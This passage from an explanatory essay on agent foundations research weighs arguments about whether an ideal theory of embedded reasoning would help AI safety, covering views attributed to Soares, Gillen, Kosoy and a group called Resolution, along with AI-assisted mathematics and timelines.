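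Another, more fundamental argument is that an ideal theory would be useless even if someone found it. In a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, one of the posts in Demski and Garrabrant's series, a reader objected to the idea that good reasoners approximate an ideal rule. For chess, such a rule might be "consult all possible chess players and weight their moves by past performance". A strong player may make similar moves, but they aren't following that rule even roughly, since they can't consult anyone. The reader argued that theories of ideal rationality get their content by assuming abilities that the agents being judged don't have. A theory for embedded agents would have to accept the agents' limits, which would make it a very different kind of theory.

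This argument works best against reflective AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism start from limits that real agents have, but they don't yet cover an agent that is part of a physical world.

### The case for a theory

Another reader compared the chess argument to saying that people don't need fluid dynamics because they only need airplanes. Soares had made a similar point to the reviewers in 2016. If a system's heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work even in ideal conditions, the approximation probably won't work very well either. Designers of such heuristics would need to know which kinds of reasoning about oneself are reliable and which cause problems.

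As the anvil problem shows, a machine's past data can't tell it what an edit to its memory would do, so its beliefs about such edits depend on assumptions built into its training. Soares wanted a theory of naturalized induction for working out which assumptions are correct. Developers can edit the memory of a copy of the machine and watch what happens, which Bensinger's lone robot couldn't do, but they can test only the changes they think of and can safely try.

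Gillen's argument is also about situations that nobody can test. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about conditions their designs have never met. For example, they can calculate whether a new bridge will survive a storm. Gillen argues that AI researchers can't do this, but would need to in order to predict how a superintelligent system will behave after long periods of learning, self-modification and contact with other agents. Resolution similarly calls for principled reasons to expect that good behavior in training will continue in situations that people can't control. Kosoy would want a detailed mathematical theory before trusting such a system, and would use experiments and other sciences to check the theory's assumptions.

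These arguments explain why a theory would be valuable, but they don't show that existing theories provide what is needed. Resolution itself expects to prove things about simplified models and doesn't aim to prove guarantees for neural networks. It says that further experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof.

AI may speed up the theoretical work. GPT-6 Astra has improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's regret bounds, but that problem was already clearly stated. Resolution suspects the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and thinks current systems are worse at this than the best human researchers. Naturalized induction still lacks some basic definitions, such as what it means for a world to contain a reasoner. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out how much AI can help, though Gillen isn't sure it will.

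The other difficulty is that there may be too little time. Gillen thinks agent foundations, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and therefore gives higher priority to delaying it. MIRI, which stopped supporting the team, also wants development to halt. Gillen and MIRI largely agree on this point, but they disagree about whether this kind of theory is worth pursuing in the meantime.
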